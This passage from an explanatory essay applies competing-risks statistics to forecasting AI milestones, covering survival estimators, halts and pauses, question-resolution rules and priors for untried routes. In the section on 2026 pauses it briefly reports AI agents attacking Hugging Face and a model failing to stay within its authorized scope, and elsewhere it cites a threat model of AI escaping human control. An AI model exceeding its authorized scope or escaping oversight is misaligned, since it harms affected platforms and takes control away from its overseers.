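In the running example, the forecaster gave route B a 50% chance of reaching a test at scale within ten years, and a 66% chance of then reaching the milestone in time, for a product of 33%. If competition for researchers cut the chance of reaching the test to 40%, and spare computing raised the chance of then reaching the milestone to 80%, the product would be 32%. Both sides could therefore be right about the step they describe, and the forecast would barely change.

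### How much AI speeds up research

METR's estimate for Anthropic, which the AI Futures Project converted to a 1.7-fold speed-up, is probably the best measurement of AI's contribution to AI research. OpenAI's figures show that its coding agents are completing more research tasks, but not how much sooner the next model will arrive.

In Burtsev's model, the forecast depends heavily on how strongly AI's gains feed back into research. If this feedback is stronger than the rate at which further progress gets harder, each gain leads to a bigger one, at least for a while. Without feedback, the model reaches general AI in 24 years, a figure chosen to match expert surveys. Weak feedback, too small to grow on itself, shortens this by 2.7 years, and the strongest case shortens it to 4.5 years. Burtsev acknowledges that nobody has measured the quantities that would tell these cases apart.

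METR's estimate also comes from a company on route A, and researchers on route B may get less help from AI. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that AI agents favor well-known methods and highly cited papers because those dominate their training data. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but the concern is plausible for a method that few people have written about.

Suppose AI assistance multiplies the hazard of each route it helps by 1.7. If it helps both routes, the median falls from 5.0 years to 2.9, and route B keeps its 29% chance of coming first. If it helps only route A, the median falls to 3.3 years and B's chance falls to 19%. The forecaster should apply the full multiplier only if her original hazards left out AI assistance, because a hazard based on recent progress already includes some of its effect.

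## Handling routes that are overtaken or halted

Suppose route A reaches the milestone in year four. The forecaster will then never observe when route B would have reached it if A had not succeeded first. B's backers may give up because what they were funding already exists, or they may go faster because systems that can do a month of software engineering can help with their research. If B succeeds in year six, that date is poor evidence about the stand-alone date she had forecast, because A's success changed the conditions B was developed under.

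Developers kept improving formal provers after AI systems that write proofs in prose reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, probably because computer-checkable proofs are useful even if another route reached gold first. Funders who support a route only to reach the milestone have less reason to continue once another route has reached it. If work on a route stops permanently, the forecaster never observes when that route would have reached the milestone.

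### The Kaplan-Meier error

The 44% stand-alone probability for mode w in the 30 machines came from the Kaplan-Meier method, the usual way to estimate a survival curve. It drops units that leave observation early from the later denominators, which is right for ordinary censoring.

The common error is to treat a rival's successes as censoring too, and report the result as the chance of coming first. In the running example with the halt included, the hazards are 0.10 a year for route A, 0.04 for route B and 0.02 for the halt. A forecaster who treats both A's successes and halts as censoring is left with only B's hazard, and gets 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%, for B by year ten. The probability that B comes first by then is 0.04 / 0.16 × (1 − exp(−1.6)), or 20%.

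Out of 1,000 possible futures, by year ten A has come first in about 500, B in 200 and a halt in 100, and none of these has happened yet in the other 200. The Kaplan-Meier figure for B is calculated as if B would have gone on to succeed at the same rate in the 600 futures where A or a halt came first as in the rest. This adds to B's 200 about 130 futures in which B would have succeeded within ten years, but only after A (about 110) or a halt (about 20).

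If the routes are independent, B would have a 33% chance of succeeding within ten years were no other route able to come first. That figure is useful to a funder, but a minister who wants to know which kind of system to prepare for needs the 20% figure.

*Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* (Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher, 2025) shows that treating the rival event as censoring gives the correct route-specific hazard. That hazard concerns only cases in which no event has happened yet, so the analyst is right to drop a case once a rival event occurs. The error comes at the last step of the calculation, when she turns the hazard into a probability of coming first without using the rivals' hazards. In the paper's example of deaths from heart disease and other causes, there is "no reason whatsoever" to read the result as describing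 a world with only one cause of death.

The Aalen-Johansen estimator corrects this step, using the same year-by-year sum as the combined forecast. For year ten, it multiplies B's hazard by the 24% chance that no event of any kind had occurred by the end of year nine, whereas the Kaplan-Meier method uses the 70% chance that B had not succeeded by then.

Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, therefore tell medical researchers to report cumulative incidence, because the Kaplan-Meier figure is biased upward. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials*, however, accepts Kaplan-Meier curves as long as readers take them to mean "as if nothing else could happen before". It recommends competing-risks methods if competing events are at least as common as the event of interest or affect more than 10% of cases. Route B meets both conditions, because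 competing events occur in 60% of futures by year ten.

### The Fine-Gray model

Fine and Gray's model, published in 1999, takes another path to the chance of coming first. Its hazard for route B is the rate at which B comes first among all futures in which B has not yet done so, including those in which A has already won. Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, acknowledge that this has puzzled many people, since B can no longer come first in those futures. They connect it to the ordinary hazard through a *reduction factor* r, the share of the group in which nothing has happened yet:

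Fine-Gray hazard = r(t) × h_B(t), where r(t) = S(t) / (1 − F_B(t))

| Year | Nothing yet | B has not come first | Reduction factor | Route-specific hazard of B | Fine-Gray hazard of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 45% | 86% | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.010 |

The Fine-Gray hazard falls because B has already lost in a growing share of the futures, even though B has become no harder. But the analyst can calculate the 20% from this hazard alone, without modelling A and the halt separately.

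The same change can raise a route's route-specific hazard and lower its Fine-Gray hazard. Suppose cheaper chips double A's route-specific hazard to 0.20 and raise B's by a quarter, to 0.05. A route-specific model correctly shows that the chips help B. But B's chance of coming first within ten years falls from 20% to 17%, and its Fine-Gray hazard is about 15% lower on average over the period. *Clarifying the interpretation of subdistribution hazard ratios in competing-risk analyses* recommends the route-specific hazard (called cause-specific in medicine) for studying what contributes to an outcome. The Fine-Gray hazard relates directly to the probability of the outcome by a given time.

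The Fine-Gray model is a poor tool for updating a forecast. If nothing has happened after five years, B still has a 20% chance of coming first in the next ten years, because all the hazards are constant. Reading the original Fine-Gray curve from year five onward gives 10%, because the curve still includes futures in which A has already won. Putter and colleagues point out that the analyst would have to recalculate the reduction factor from each new starting date.

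Route-specific hazards are better than the Fine-Gray model for forecasting AI milestones, because the forecaster can revise the hazard for one route at a time and update the forecast each year that passes without the milestone being reached. The Fine-Gray model would suit a historian who had records of several hundred technology races and wanted to know which features of a project are associated with coming first.

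### What first arrivals cannot reveal

No one can tell from first arrivals alone whether the routes were correlated. Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that a model with independent routes can always reproduce the record of first arrivals exactly.

The proof builds the independent model directly. Let Q_j(t) be the probability that a case lasts beyond time t and then ends through cause j. The analyst gives each cause the hazard

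h_j(t) = −Q_j′(t) / ΣQ_i(t)

The numerator is the rate at which cases end through cause j, and the denominator is the probability that nothing has happened yet, so the fraction is the route-specific hazard. Independent causes with these hazards would give the same probabilities for dates and winners as the original causes, however strongly those were correlated. A good fit from an independent model is therefore no evidence that the causes are independent. Tsiatis noted that researchers had often missed this.

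For example, if the shared factor Z from the previous section has a variance of 1 and we ignore the halt, B's route-specific hazard is 0.04 / (1 + 0.14 t) and A's is 0.10 / (1 + 0.14 t). One forecaster might accept this model, while another believes that the routes are independent and have these same hazards. Both would give the same probabilities for which route arrives first and when. But the first would give B a 29% stand-alone chance of arriving within ten years, and the second would give it 22%.

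The gap can be much larger. Tsiatis invented two causes of death for which the chance of escaping the first until age t₁ and the second until age t₂ is

exp(−0.1 t₁ − 0.2 t₂ − δ t₁ t₂)

where δ controls how strongly they are linked. Whatever δ is, 61% of individuals would survive to age 5 (in arbitrary units) if only the first cause existed. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate 47% if δ were 0.02 and 17% if it were 0.1, without making any mistake in her arithmetic.

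*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which data on variables that affect the hazards can be used to recover the correlation between the risks. For AI, that would require data from many comparable races with different levels of, say, funding, and assumptions about how funding affects each hazard. Tsiatis recommended studying the biology behind the risks instead. The AI equivalent is to find out which chips, people and ideas the routes share, and judge the correlation from that.

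### How wide the range is

First arrivals set limits on B's stand-alone probability. *A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables* (Bedford and Meilijson, 1997) restates bounds that Peterson derived in 1976. The lower bound is the chance that B has come first, and the upper bound is the chance that any event has happened.

In the running example, B came first in 20% of futures by year ten and had not succeeded in another 20%. In the remaining 60%, A or a halt came first, and B might have followed within days or not for decades. B's stand-alone probability could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and only the assumption of independence justifies choosing 33% from that range.

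This range is too wide to be a useful forecast, but it is good for checking one. An expert who gives B a 20% chance of coming first within ten years but only a 15% stand-alone chance of succeeding in that time has contradicted herself. Bedford and Meilijson add a stricter condition, that the gap between the stand-alone probability and the probability of coming first can never shrink over time. The gap at any date is the chance that B would have succeeded by that date but too late to be first, and this chance can't fall as time passes. In the example, B has a 14% chance of coming first by year five. If the expert puts its stand-alone chance by then at 35%, the gap is 21 percentage points. Her stand-alone figure for year ten must therefore be at least 41%, which is the 20% chance of coming first plus that gap.

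Assumptions about the shape of the curve narrow the range further. Suppose the forecaster is sure that B's stand-alone hazard is constant but knows nothing about the correlation. Bedford and Meilijson's conditions then allow any hazard from 0.04 to just under 0.16, so B's stand-alone chance of reaching the milestone within ten years is between 33% and 80%. The lower bound is the Kaplan-Meier figure, which was far too high as an estimate of B's chance of coming first.

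*Bounds in competing risks models and the war on cancer* applies such bounds to the claim that the "war on cancer" had failed. Many people drew that conclusion because the age-adjusted American death rate from cancer was about the same in 2000 as in the early 1970s. Over the same period, deaths from heart disease fell sharply. Some people who survived heart disease would have lived long enough to die of cancer, so a flat cancer rate could hide progress against cancer. Similarly, a new learning method may be improving even if it never reaches a milestone first while language models are improving quickly.

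### Permanent halts

A permanent halt with a hazard of 0.02 a year raises the total hazard from 0.14 to 0.16. The chance that the milestone arrives within t years is then

0.14 / 0.16 × (1 − exp(−0.16 t))

This lowers the ten-year chance from 75% to 70%. It also caps the eventual chance at 0.14 / 0.16, or 87.5%.

| Hazard of a permanent halt | Arrives within 10 years | Ever arrives | Median | Median among cases where it arrives |
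|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 100% | 5.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 0.02 | 70% | 87.5% | 5.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 0.10 | 53% | 58% | 8.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.20 | 40% | 41% | Never | 2.0 years |

As the halt becomes more likely, the median over all cases moves later, but the median among cases where the milestone arrives moves earlier. A halt has more time to prevent a late arrival than an early one, so the arrivals that remain are mostly early. In the last row, the milestone probably never arrives, but someone who reads only "if it arrives, the median is two years away" might think that row was the most optimistic forecast in the table.

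A forecast that assumes nothing halts development differs from one that assumes the milestone arrives. In the example, the median is 5.0 years if halts are ruled out, but 4.3 years among the futures in which the milestone arrives. The August forecasts for an Automated Coder by Lifland and colleagues assume no halt, so the forecaster corrects them by adding the halt as a competing event. To correct a forecast that assumes arrival, the forecaster multiplies its probabilities by the chance that the milestone ever arrives. In the example, that chance is 87.5% and 80% of arrivals come within ten years, so the chance of arrival within ten years is 70%.

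A constant hazard is probably a worse approximation for halts than for routes, because catastrophes and bans become more likely as AI gets more capable. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models the period between the Automated Coder and AI that dominates top human experts at nearly all mental work. Following an example by the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control if developers cover that period at full speed, in 18 months. That is a hazard of about 0.92 a year, 46 times the hazard of a halt in the running example.

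Most of this danger comes after a milestone like a month of software engineering, so it affects forecasts of later milestones much more. It also might not halt progress, since AI systems that had escaped human control could keep improving. The milestone's definition would then have to specify whether an ability counts when nobody is left to test it.

### Pauses

A pause delays the milestone without preventing it. If all work stops for the first two years and then resumes at the old hazards, work happens in only eight of the next ten years, and the ten-year chance is 1 − exp(−0.14 × 8), or 67%. Pauses can also start at random. In the last row below, they start with a hazard of 10% per year and last two years on average. The calculation separately tracks the probability that the milestone has not been reached and work is under way, and the probability that it has not been reached and work is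 paused.

| Interruption | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Ever | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 94% | 100% | 5.0 years |
| Permanent halt, hazard 0.02 | 70% | 84% | 87.5% | 5.3 years |
| Certain two-year pause at the start | 67% | 92% | 100% | 7.0 years |
| Random pauses | 69% | 90% | 100% | 5.7 years |

The certain pause lowers the chance of arrival within ten years more than the small risk of a permanent halt does, but over twenty years the risk of a permanent halt lowers it more. A forecast for a single date can't distinguish the two, so the forecaster should give the chance of arrival by at least two dates and the chance of never arriving. The distinction also depends on her horizon, since a fifteen-year ban that starts tomorrow affects a ten-year forecast in the same way as a permanent ban.

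These figures assume that the routes resume where they stopped, but computing power may keep growing during a pause. In Gan's main scenario, it doubles every six months, and quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of research. After a year's pause, a lab could therefore follow its old schedule, one year late, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Gan proposes spending much of the difference on safety research. If the lab went back to using half, the same equations imply that it would finish the 18-month period in about 11 months, so a twelve-month pause would delay the final milestone by only about five months. This result depends on chip production continuing throughout the pause, which a strict ban might prevent.

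The effect of a halt also depends on who stops. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the closest rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped advancing. A three-year pause in the leading country alone might therefore delay the milestone by roughly one year, if the rival caught up and then continued at the leader's earlier pace.

### The OpenAI pauses of 2026

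OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show how hard it can be to classify a real interruption. In August, after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the company said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). This short delay at one company is over, and even a two-week stop on every route would lower the running example's ten-year chance by only about 0.1 percentage points.

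The pause that OpenAI announced in September was broader and covered training of its most capable models. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) reports that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI gave a condition for restarting but no date, so the forecaster should treat the pause as having an unknown length. She might allow a small chance that OpenAI never resumes, but other companies could still pursue route A.

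OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Whether this delays a milestone depends on the milestone's definition. If a system that only its developer can use counts, shelving a release hides the result but doesn't delay the milestone. The running example requires a test in which independent engineers judge work on assignments from working firms. An unreleased model could have the ability for months before anyone ran that test, so the recorded date would be late even though progress had not slowed.

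### Settling questions about overtaken routes

Suppose a forecasting site asks, "Will route B reach the milestone within ten years?", and route A reaches it in year four. The site needs a rule for this case before anyone forecasts, because the rule changes the correct answer:

| If A or a halt comes first | Correct forecast for B |
|---|---|
| The question resolves "no" | 20% |
| The site voids the question and returns all stakes | 50% |
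| The question counts only if neither A nor a halt happens within ten years | 33% |

Resolving "no" turns the question into whether route B will reach the milestone first. Its great advantage is that the question always resolves, so the site can score everyone. But forecasters can earn as much by studying route A as by studying B, and someone who wrongly thought B was hopeless gets credit when A wins. People who bet on "no" also gain if the judges accept a doubtful claim that A has reached the milestone.

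Voiding gives a misleading number, though it looks fairer to B. The question counts only if B comes first (20% of futures) or nothing happens in ten years (another 20%), so the correct forecast is about 50%. The site keeps B's early wins but discards the futures in which B was slow and A overtook it. The rule also gives people who expect A to win soon little reason to take part, because they expect to get their money back. Someone who bet on B but has lost faith in it would want the judges to declare A the winner, to get the stake back.

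The conditional version is the closest to a question about B itself. Its 33% matches B's stand-alone probability only because the routes in the example are independent. With the shared factor, the conditional probability would be 17% and the stand-alone probability 29%, and a funder who supports B as insurance needs the conditional probability. However, the site can't settle the question until year ten, even if B succeeds in year two. By then, B's success may have changed how fast people work on A, which affects whether the condition holds.

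For most purposes, a site should ask "Will route B be the first to reach the milestone within ten years?" and resolve it "no" if anything else gets there first. The wording then matches the resolution rule, so readers won't mistake a low forecast for a judgement that B doesn't work. If a funder needs to know about B itself, the site can add the conditional version as a separate question. It is best to void a question only when it can't be resolved, for example if nobody can tell which route a hybrid system belongs to.

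## Estimating routes that have never succeeded

No system has reached the running example's milestone by any route, and route B has no trend to extend. The forecaster multiplied two guesses to get route B's hazard of 0.04 a year. She can check that figure against how long people have tried without success.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose each year of research has the same chance p of success. The probability of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that the failures leave plausible, a forecaster can set this probability to 5% and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the 95% upper bound on the chance per year is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

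People usually date AI research from a meeting at Dartmouth in 1956, which gives seventy years without a success. The bound is therefore 3/70, or 4.3% a year, which comes to about 35% over ten years, only just above Route B's 33%. If B's hazard had been 0.04 ever since 1956, the chance of seventy years without a success would have been 6%. To defend the 33%, the forecaster needs some argument that the hazard should now be higher than its past average, such as that researchers have far more computing power.

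The bound means that if p were above 4.3%, such a long run of failures would happen less than 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that p is below 4.3%. The failures are also fully consistent with a p of zero. To get a forecast instead of a limit, she has to say what she believed about p before the first trial.

### Laplace's rule and its general form

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He started by assuming that every success probability p between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After n failures in a row, his *rule of succession* gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then taking the fraction of trials that succeeded.

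Laplace's rule of succession gives a believable figure for today but an absurd one for 1956. With one-year trials, it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of AI research and 91% within the first ten. The ten-year figure also changes with the length of a trial, to 83% for two-year trials and 99% for monthly ones.

The remedy is to choose more sensible odds for the first trial. Let its chance be 1/f, which amounts to one imaginary success and f − 1 imaginary failures. After n real failures there is one success in f + n observations, so the next trial has a chance of 1/(f + n) of succeeding and (f + n − 1)/(f + n) of failing. To fail m more times, she multiplies m fractions of this kind. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (f + n − 1)/(f + n + m − 1). The chance of at least one success within m more trials is therefore

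m / (f + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where f is 2. With yearly trials, the formula gives:

| f | Chance in the first year | Chance within the first 100 years | Chance in the next 10 years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99% | 12% |
| 50 | 2% | 67% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% | 5.6% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 25% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure lower an optimist's estimate far more than a pessimist's. They cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/72 if f is 2, but only from 1/300 to 1/370 if f is 300. This record of failure alone can therefore justify a ten-year chance of about 12%, but not 1%. An estimate as low as 1% has to come mostly from a high f, meaning a belief that the problem looked extremely hard before anyone started.

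### Davidson's starting odds

Tom Davidson worked out this approach for AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. (A *prior* is a belief held before looking at further evidence.) He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had built AGI yet. He then asked what that person should believe about when AGI will arrive. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, and he counted any route to it.

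To choose f, he compared AGI with four groups of past or possible achievements:

| Comparison | Reasoning | Suggested chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Eleven past successes took a median of 75 years | 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic |
| Transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Higher odds for each would predict too many arrivals per decade | Below 1/100 |
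| Inventions that transformed work and society | History contains perhaps two | Below 1/130 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | How often mathematicians settle an open one | About 1/170 |

Davidson called all of these arguments weak. He thought the first comparison the most relevant, but a list of past successes leaves out the fields that failed, so he added the cautious figure. He settled on 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. By 2020 there had been 64 failed years. For the 16 years to 2036, the formula gives a chance of 16 / (300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4.2%. The ends of his range give 1.5% and 8.9%.

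He could also change the number of imaginary successes, v, which sets how firmly to hold the starting odds. After n failures, the next trial's chance is 1/(f + n/v). With f at 100, a hundred failures cut the yearly chance from 1/100 to 1/200 if v is 1, to 1/1,100 if v is 0.1, and only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson found the reaction too strong at 0.1 and too weak at 10. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1, and moving from 1 to 0.5 lowers his 4.2% only to 3.6%.

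A forecaster can set f without directly judging how likely the first trial was to succeed. Suppose she thinks the field had a 10% chance of success in its first twenty years. That makes f 181 with yearly trials and 2,161 with monthly ones, and after 64 years of failure both give a 6.2% chance of success in the next sixteen. A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of the report, called the method useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" of AGI is, let alone how likely it was to succeed. The objection is partly right, since AI research didn't arrive in yearly attempts. But with f set this way, the length of a trial doesn't affect the forecast, though the 10% is still a guess.

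The starting date matters much less when years are weighted by technological progress. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, counting all seven thousand failed years equally would cut the chance by 2036 to about 0.2%, whatever f is. Davidson gave ancient years little weight because they contained very little technological progress. Everything before 1956 then counted as about 139 trials, and his estimate fell only from 4.2% to 3.1%.

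### Counting effort instead of years

Yearly trials treat 1960 and 2020 alike, although far more people worked on AI in 2020. Davidson therefore tried two other kinds of trial.

A trial can be defined as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines" assumed that a 1/300 chance of success per year suited a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research. It estimated from counts of published papers that AI research was growing at about 11% a year, so each year of AI research counts as about two and a half normal years. The 64 years without success then count as about 159 and the next 16 as about 40, which makes the chance of success by 2036 40 / (300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%.

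The other is a 1% increase in the computing used for the largest training run. Davidson guessed that five doublings of computing were worth one doubling of researcher-years, partly because better algorithms had cut the computing needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold while research effort roughly doubled. On his numbers, one doubling of computing is worth about 3.3 normal years. He expected the largest run of 2036 to cost between $100 million and $100 billion, which gave probabilities of 7% at the low end and 13% at the high end. Adding estimates based on the brain and evolution, some of which start the count much later, raised his central figure for computing to 15%.

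When computing grows quickly, each year contains many more trials. Suppose the computing used in the largest training run has quadrupled every year since 2020 and will keep doing so. Each calendar year then counts as 6.6 normal years, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years rises from the 2.6% in the table to 11%. If the fast growth lasts only four more years and computing then doubles every two and a half years, the chance is 6%.

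However, these trials mostly belong to route A. The largest runs train language models, so they test whether larger language models are enough and provide little evidence about a method that doesn't start from one. For route B, the forecaster should count only the effort put into that route, perhaps with some allowance for cheaper chips, which everyone can use.

She should also ask what could justify B's 33%. Even with f at 2, the formula reaches 33% only if the next ten years contain about half as many trials as all the years before them. In a field that grows by 11% a year, this condition is met if trials are counted in raw researcher-years, but not if they are counted in percentage increases. Davidson preferred percentage increases because raw researcher-years ignore diminishing returns. The running example's milestone is easier than AGI, which supports a higher probability. Still, 33%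 is optimistic, and it depends on specific evidence about the new method that this approach leaves out.

### Davidson's results

Davidson combined the three kinds of trial, with an initial weight of 30% on each and the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then updated the weights because AGI had not arrived by 2020, which was less likely under some of these models than others. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Cautious inputs lowered the 2036 estimate to 1%, and aggressive inputs raised it to 18%.

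Each failure makes it more likely that a project is impossible, since an impossible project would always fail. After 64 failures, an initial 20% probability of impossibility rises to 23% if f is 300, but to 67% if f is 10. Davidson thought the jump to 67% was unreasonable and took it as a strong reason to keep f above 20.

The method ignores everything that AI systems have learned to do. Davidson acknowledged that this made his near-term chances too high, because the systems of 2021 were clearly not close to AGI. He suggested correcting for this by counting the years up to 2025 as failures in advance, which cut the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. The same omission now makes the estimate too low, because the method takes no account of reasoning models or time horizons. A forecaster who knows about them has good reason to go well above 4.6% for AGI by any route. Epoch AI's 2022 review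 gave Davidson's model a weight of 0.28 and Cotra's biological anchors a weight of 0.50. The starting odds are most useful for routes like B, where the forecaster has little other evidence.

### The rule that a wait lasts as long again

An even simpler rule needs no starting odds at all. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott argued in 1993 that if you come across something at a random moment in its life, the share of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

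t / (T + t)

The median remaining time is T. There is a 25% chance that the end comes within T/3 and a 25% chance that it takes more than 3T. People call the same idea Lindy's law when they apply it to things like books, which tend to stay in print longer the longer they have already been in print. The general formula approaches this method once n is much larger than f. After seventy years without AGI, this method gives a 12.5% chance of AGI in the next ten, almost the same as Laplace's rule.

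The Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* puts the median wait for the next idea as important as the transformer at nine years. It applies the same rule to modern deep learning, which it dates to 2010, and gets a median wait of sixteen years for another advance of that size, with a 25% chance of one within about five. On this argument, someone who thinks AGI needs a change as big as either one should give the new idea about a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. The essay argues that fields gain researchers as the easy ideas run out, and that the two effects have roughly cancelled in the past.

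This estimate is a fair answer to anyone who argues that AGI won't arrive in their lifetime because it needs a new paradigm. It is weaker as a date for AGI, because the rule estimates when the next big idea will arrive, and that idea might not be the right one. If each such idea has a one in three chance of being what AGI needs, the median wait for the right idea rises from nine years to 27, and the 25% point rises from three years to nine. Developing the idea would take additional time.

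The result also depends on which dates go on the list. The essay's history includes the training of chatbots on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024, and anyone who counted those as new paradigms would expect the next one in about two years. The same history includes the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered network) in 1967 and nothing more until 2010. A forecaster who used the rule in 1976 would have expected to wait another nine years, but the wait was 34. Under the rule, a wait at least that long had a 21% chance, so this one case doesn't refute it.

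Davidson objected that the rule ignores what people already knew. A building that has stood for one month will probably not fall down in the next, because most buildings last for decades. In the general formula, f contains this knowledge, and dropping f makes the expected wait too short unless the wait has already been much longer than anyone expected. Nine years is not obviously a long wait for an idea as important as the transformer, so Davidson's objection has some force here.

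A reader of the *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post that announced Davidson's work, made the opposite complaint. Interest in AI timelines has grown, so most people who ever ask when AGI will arrive will ask shortly before it does. If their number grows exponentially, the typical asker lives one doubling time before AGI. But forecasters in 1980 or 2000 could have reasoned the same way, and they would have been wrong. A forecaster knows what year it is, so she need not treat herself as a randomly chosen asker.

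### An unknown number of missing insights

Another approach is to guess how many ideas are missing. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that a strong mind probably needs several algorithmic ideas, and that no system contains them by default. He sees no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of these ideas, so he concludes that forecasts should spread probability over a wide range of dates.

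He has suggested modelling this with a mixture of *Erlang distributions*. An Erlang distribution describes the total wait for k events that come one after another at a constant average rate. The mixture allows for not knowing k. Suppose route B lacks between one and five insights, with equal odds on each number, and that researchers find one every six years on average:

| Insights missing | Chance of finding them all within 10 years |
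|---|---|
| 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 5 | 3% |
| Unknown (the average) | 33% |

The average equals route B's 33%, but the hazard rises from 0.033 to 0.067 by year twenty, because researchers have probably found some of the insights by then. The chance of success within twenty years is 62%, compared with 55% for a constant hazard of 0.04. Under Gott's rule, the hazard falls with every year of waiting instead of rising.

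The hazard rises because the forecaster assumes that at most five insights are needed. If each new insight instead had a 24% chance of being the last one needed, regardless of how many came before it, the hazard would stay constant at 0.04. If the forecaster is also unsure how often insights come, years of failure are evidence that they are rare, which lowers the hazard. She can therefore make the hazard follow almost any curve by changing assumptions that nobody can check.

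Davidson also tested models with several steps. They made early success much less likely than his main model did, as they should. But when he held the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed, the models' yearly chances after fifty years agreed within a factor of about two. His 4.2% estimate rose to 5.4% with two separate requirements for AGI instead of one, and to 6.9% with a hundred. It rose because the only assumption in these models is that something is still missing, which might be a single step. A forecaster who believes that several steps remain has to add that assumption herself, which will lower her estimate.

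An older model estimates progress through the list of insights needed for AGI. It starts with a guess at the fraction that researchers have already found, then assumes that they will find the rest at a steady rate, fitted to major discoveries since 1945. According to Epoch AI's review, the model gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 15% chance by 2100. Both the length of the list and the steady rate are doubtful. Discoveries may slow down once the easy ones have been made, or speed up as more people look for them. Epoch AI's staff gave the model a weight of only 0.03.

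Abram Demski, who argued with Benson-Tilsen in the same exchange, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60%. One of his reasons is that leading labs have changed their methods twice in a few years, first with training on human feedback and then with reasoning models, so they aren't limited to scaling. He also thinks AI can speed up the search for the abilities it still lacks. If AI systems take over the routine parts of research, people will have more time for new ideas, and a failed attempt will set them back little because they can try again.

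Benson-Tilsen replies that most researchers never have an idea of the kind he means and a lucky few have one, so ten times as much spare time won't produce ten times as many. He doubts that AI will more than double the speed of the research that matters, and he gives the current work of OpenAI and similar labs less than a 4% chance of producing AGI by 2030. Much of the disagreement is about whether human feedback and reasoning models count as insights. Counting them means researchers are finding about one insight every two years. Without them, the rate could be one every few decades, and nothing in the record since 2017 would show it.

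### Late starts and routes that never arrive

A route's lack of success is evidence about its difficulty only if people have been trying it. Very few people work on brain emulation, so its lack of success is weak evidence about how hard it is. A forecaster who expects serious work to begin later can add a *start delay* of d years, during which the hazard is zero.

A route may also be unable to succeed at all. The *never-arrives share* is the probability of this, and statisticians call it the cure fraction, because patients who are cured never have the relapse that everyone is waiting for. It does the same job as the 15% chance of a plateau for route A, or the scenarios in which Sandberg's hardware never became good enough. (Surveys that ask whether scaling will be enough bear on route A's share.) If B has a probability q of being feasible, its stand-alone probability after the delay is

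G_B(t) = q × (1 − exp(−h (t − d)))

Suppose B has a 50% chance of being feasible and a hazard of 0.04 per year if it is. Leaving the halt aside, the chance that B does not succeed within ten years is 50% + 50% × 67%, or 84%. The chance that A does not succeed in that time is 37%, so the chance that neither does is 37% × 84%, or 31%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 69%.

| Assumption about route B | Either route within 10 years | B first within 10 years |
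|---|---|---|
| Certainly feasible, starts now | 75% | 22% |
| 50% feasible, starts now | 69% | 11% |
| 50% feasible, starts in 3 years | 68% | 7% |
| Not feasible | 63% | 0% |

The three-year delay hardly changes the forecast date, because even without it, route A accounts for most of the chance of reaching the milestone in the early years. The delay matters much more to B's backers, who lose about two-fifths of their chance of coming first.

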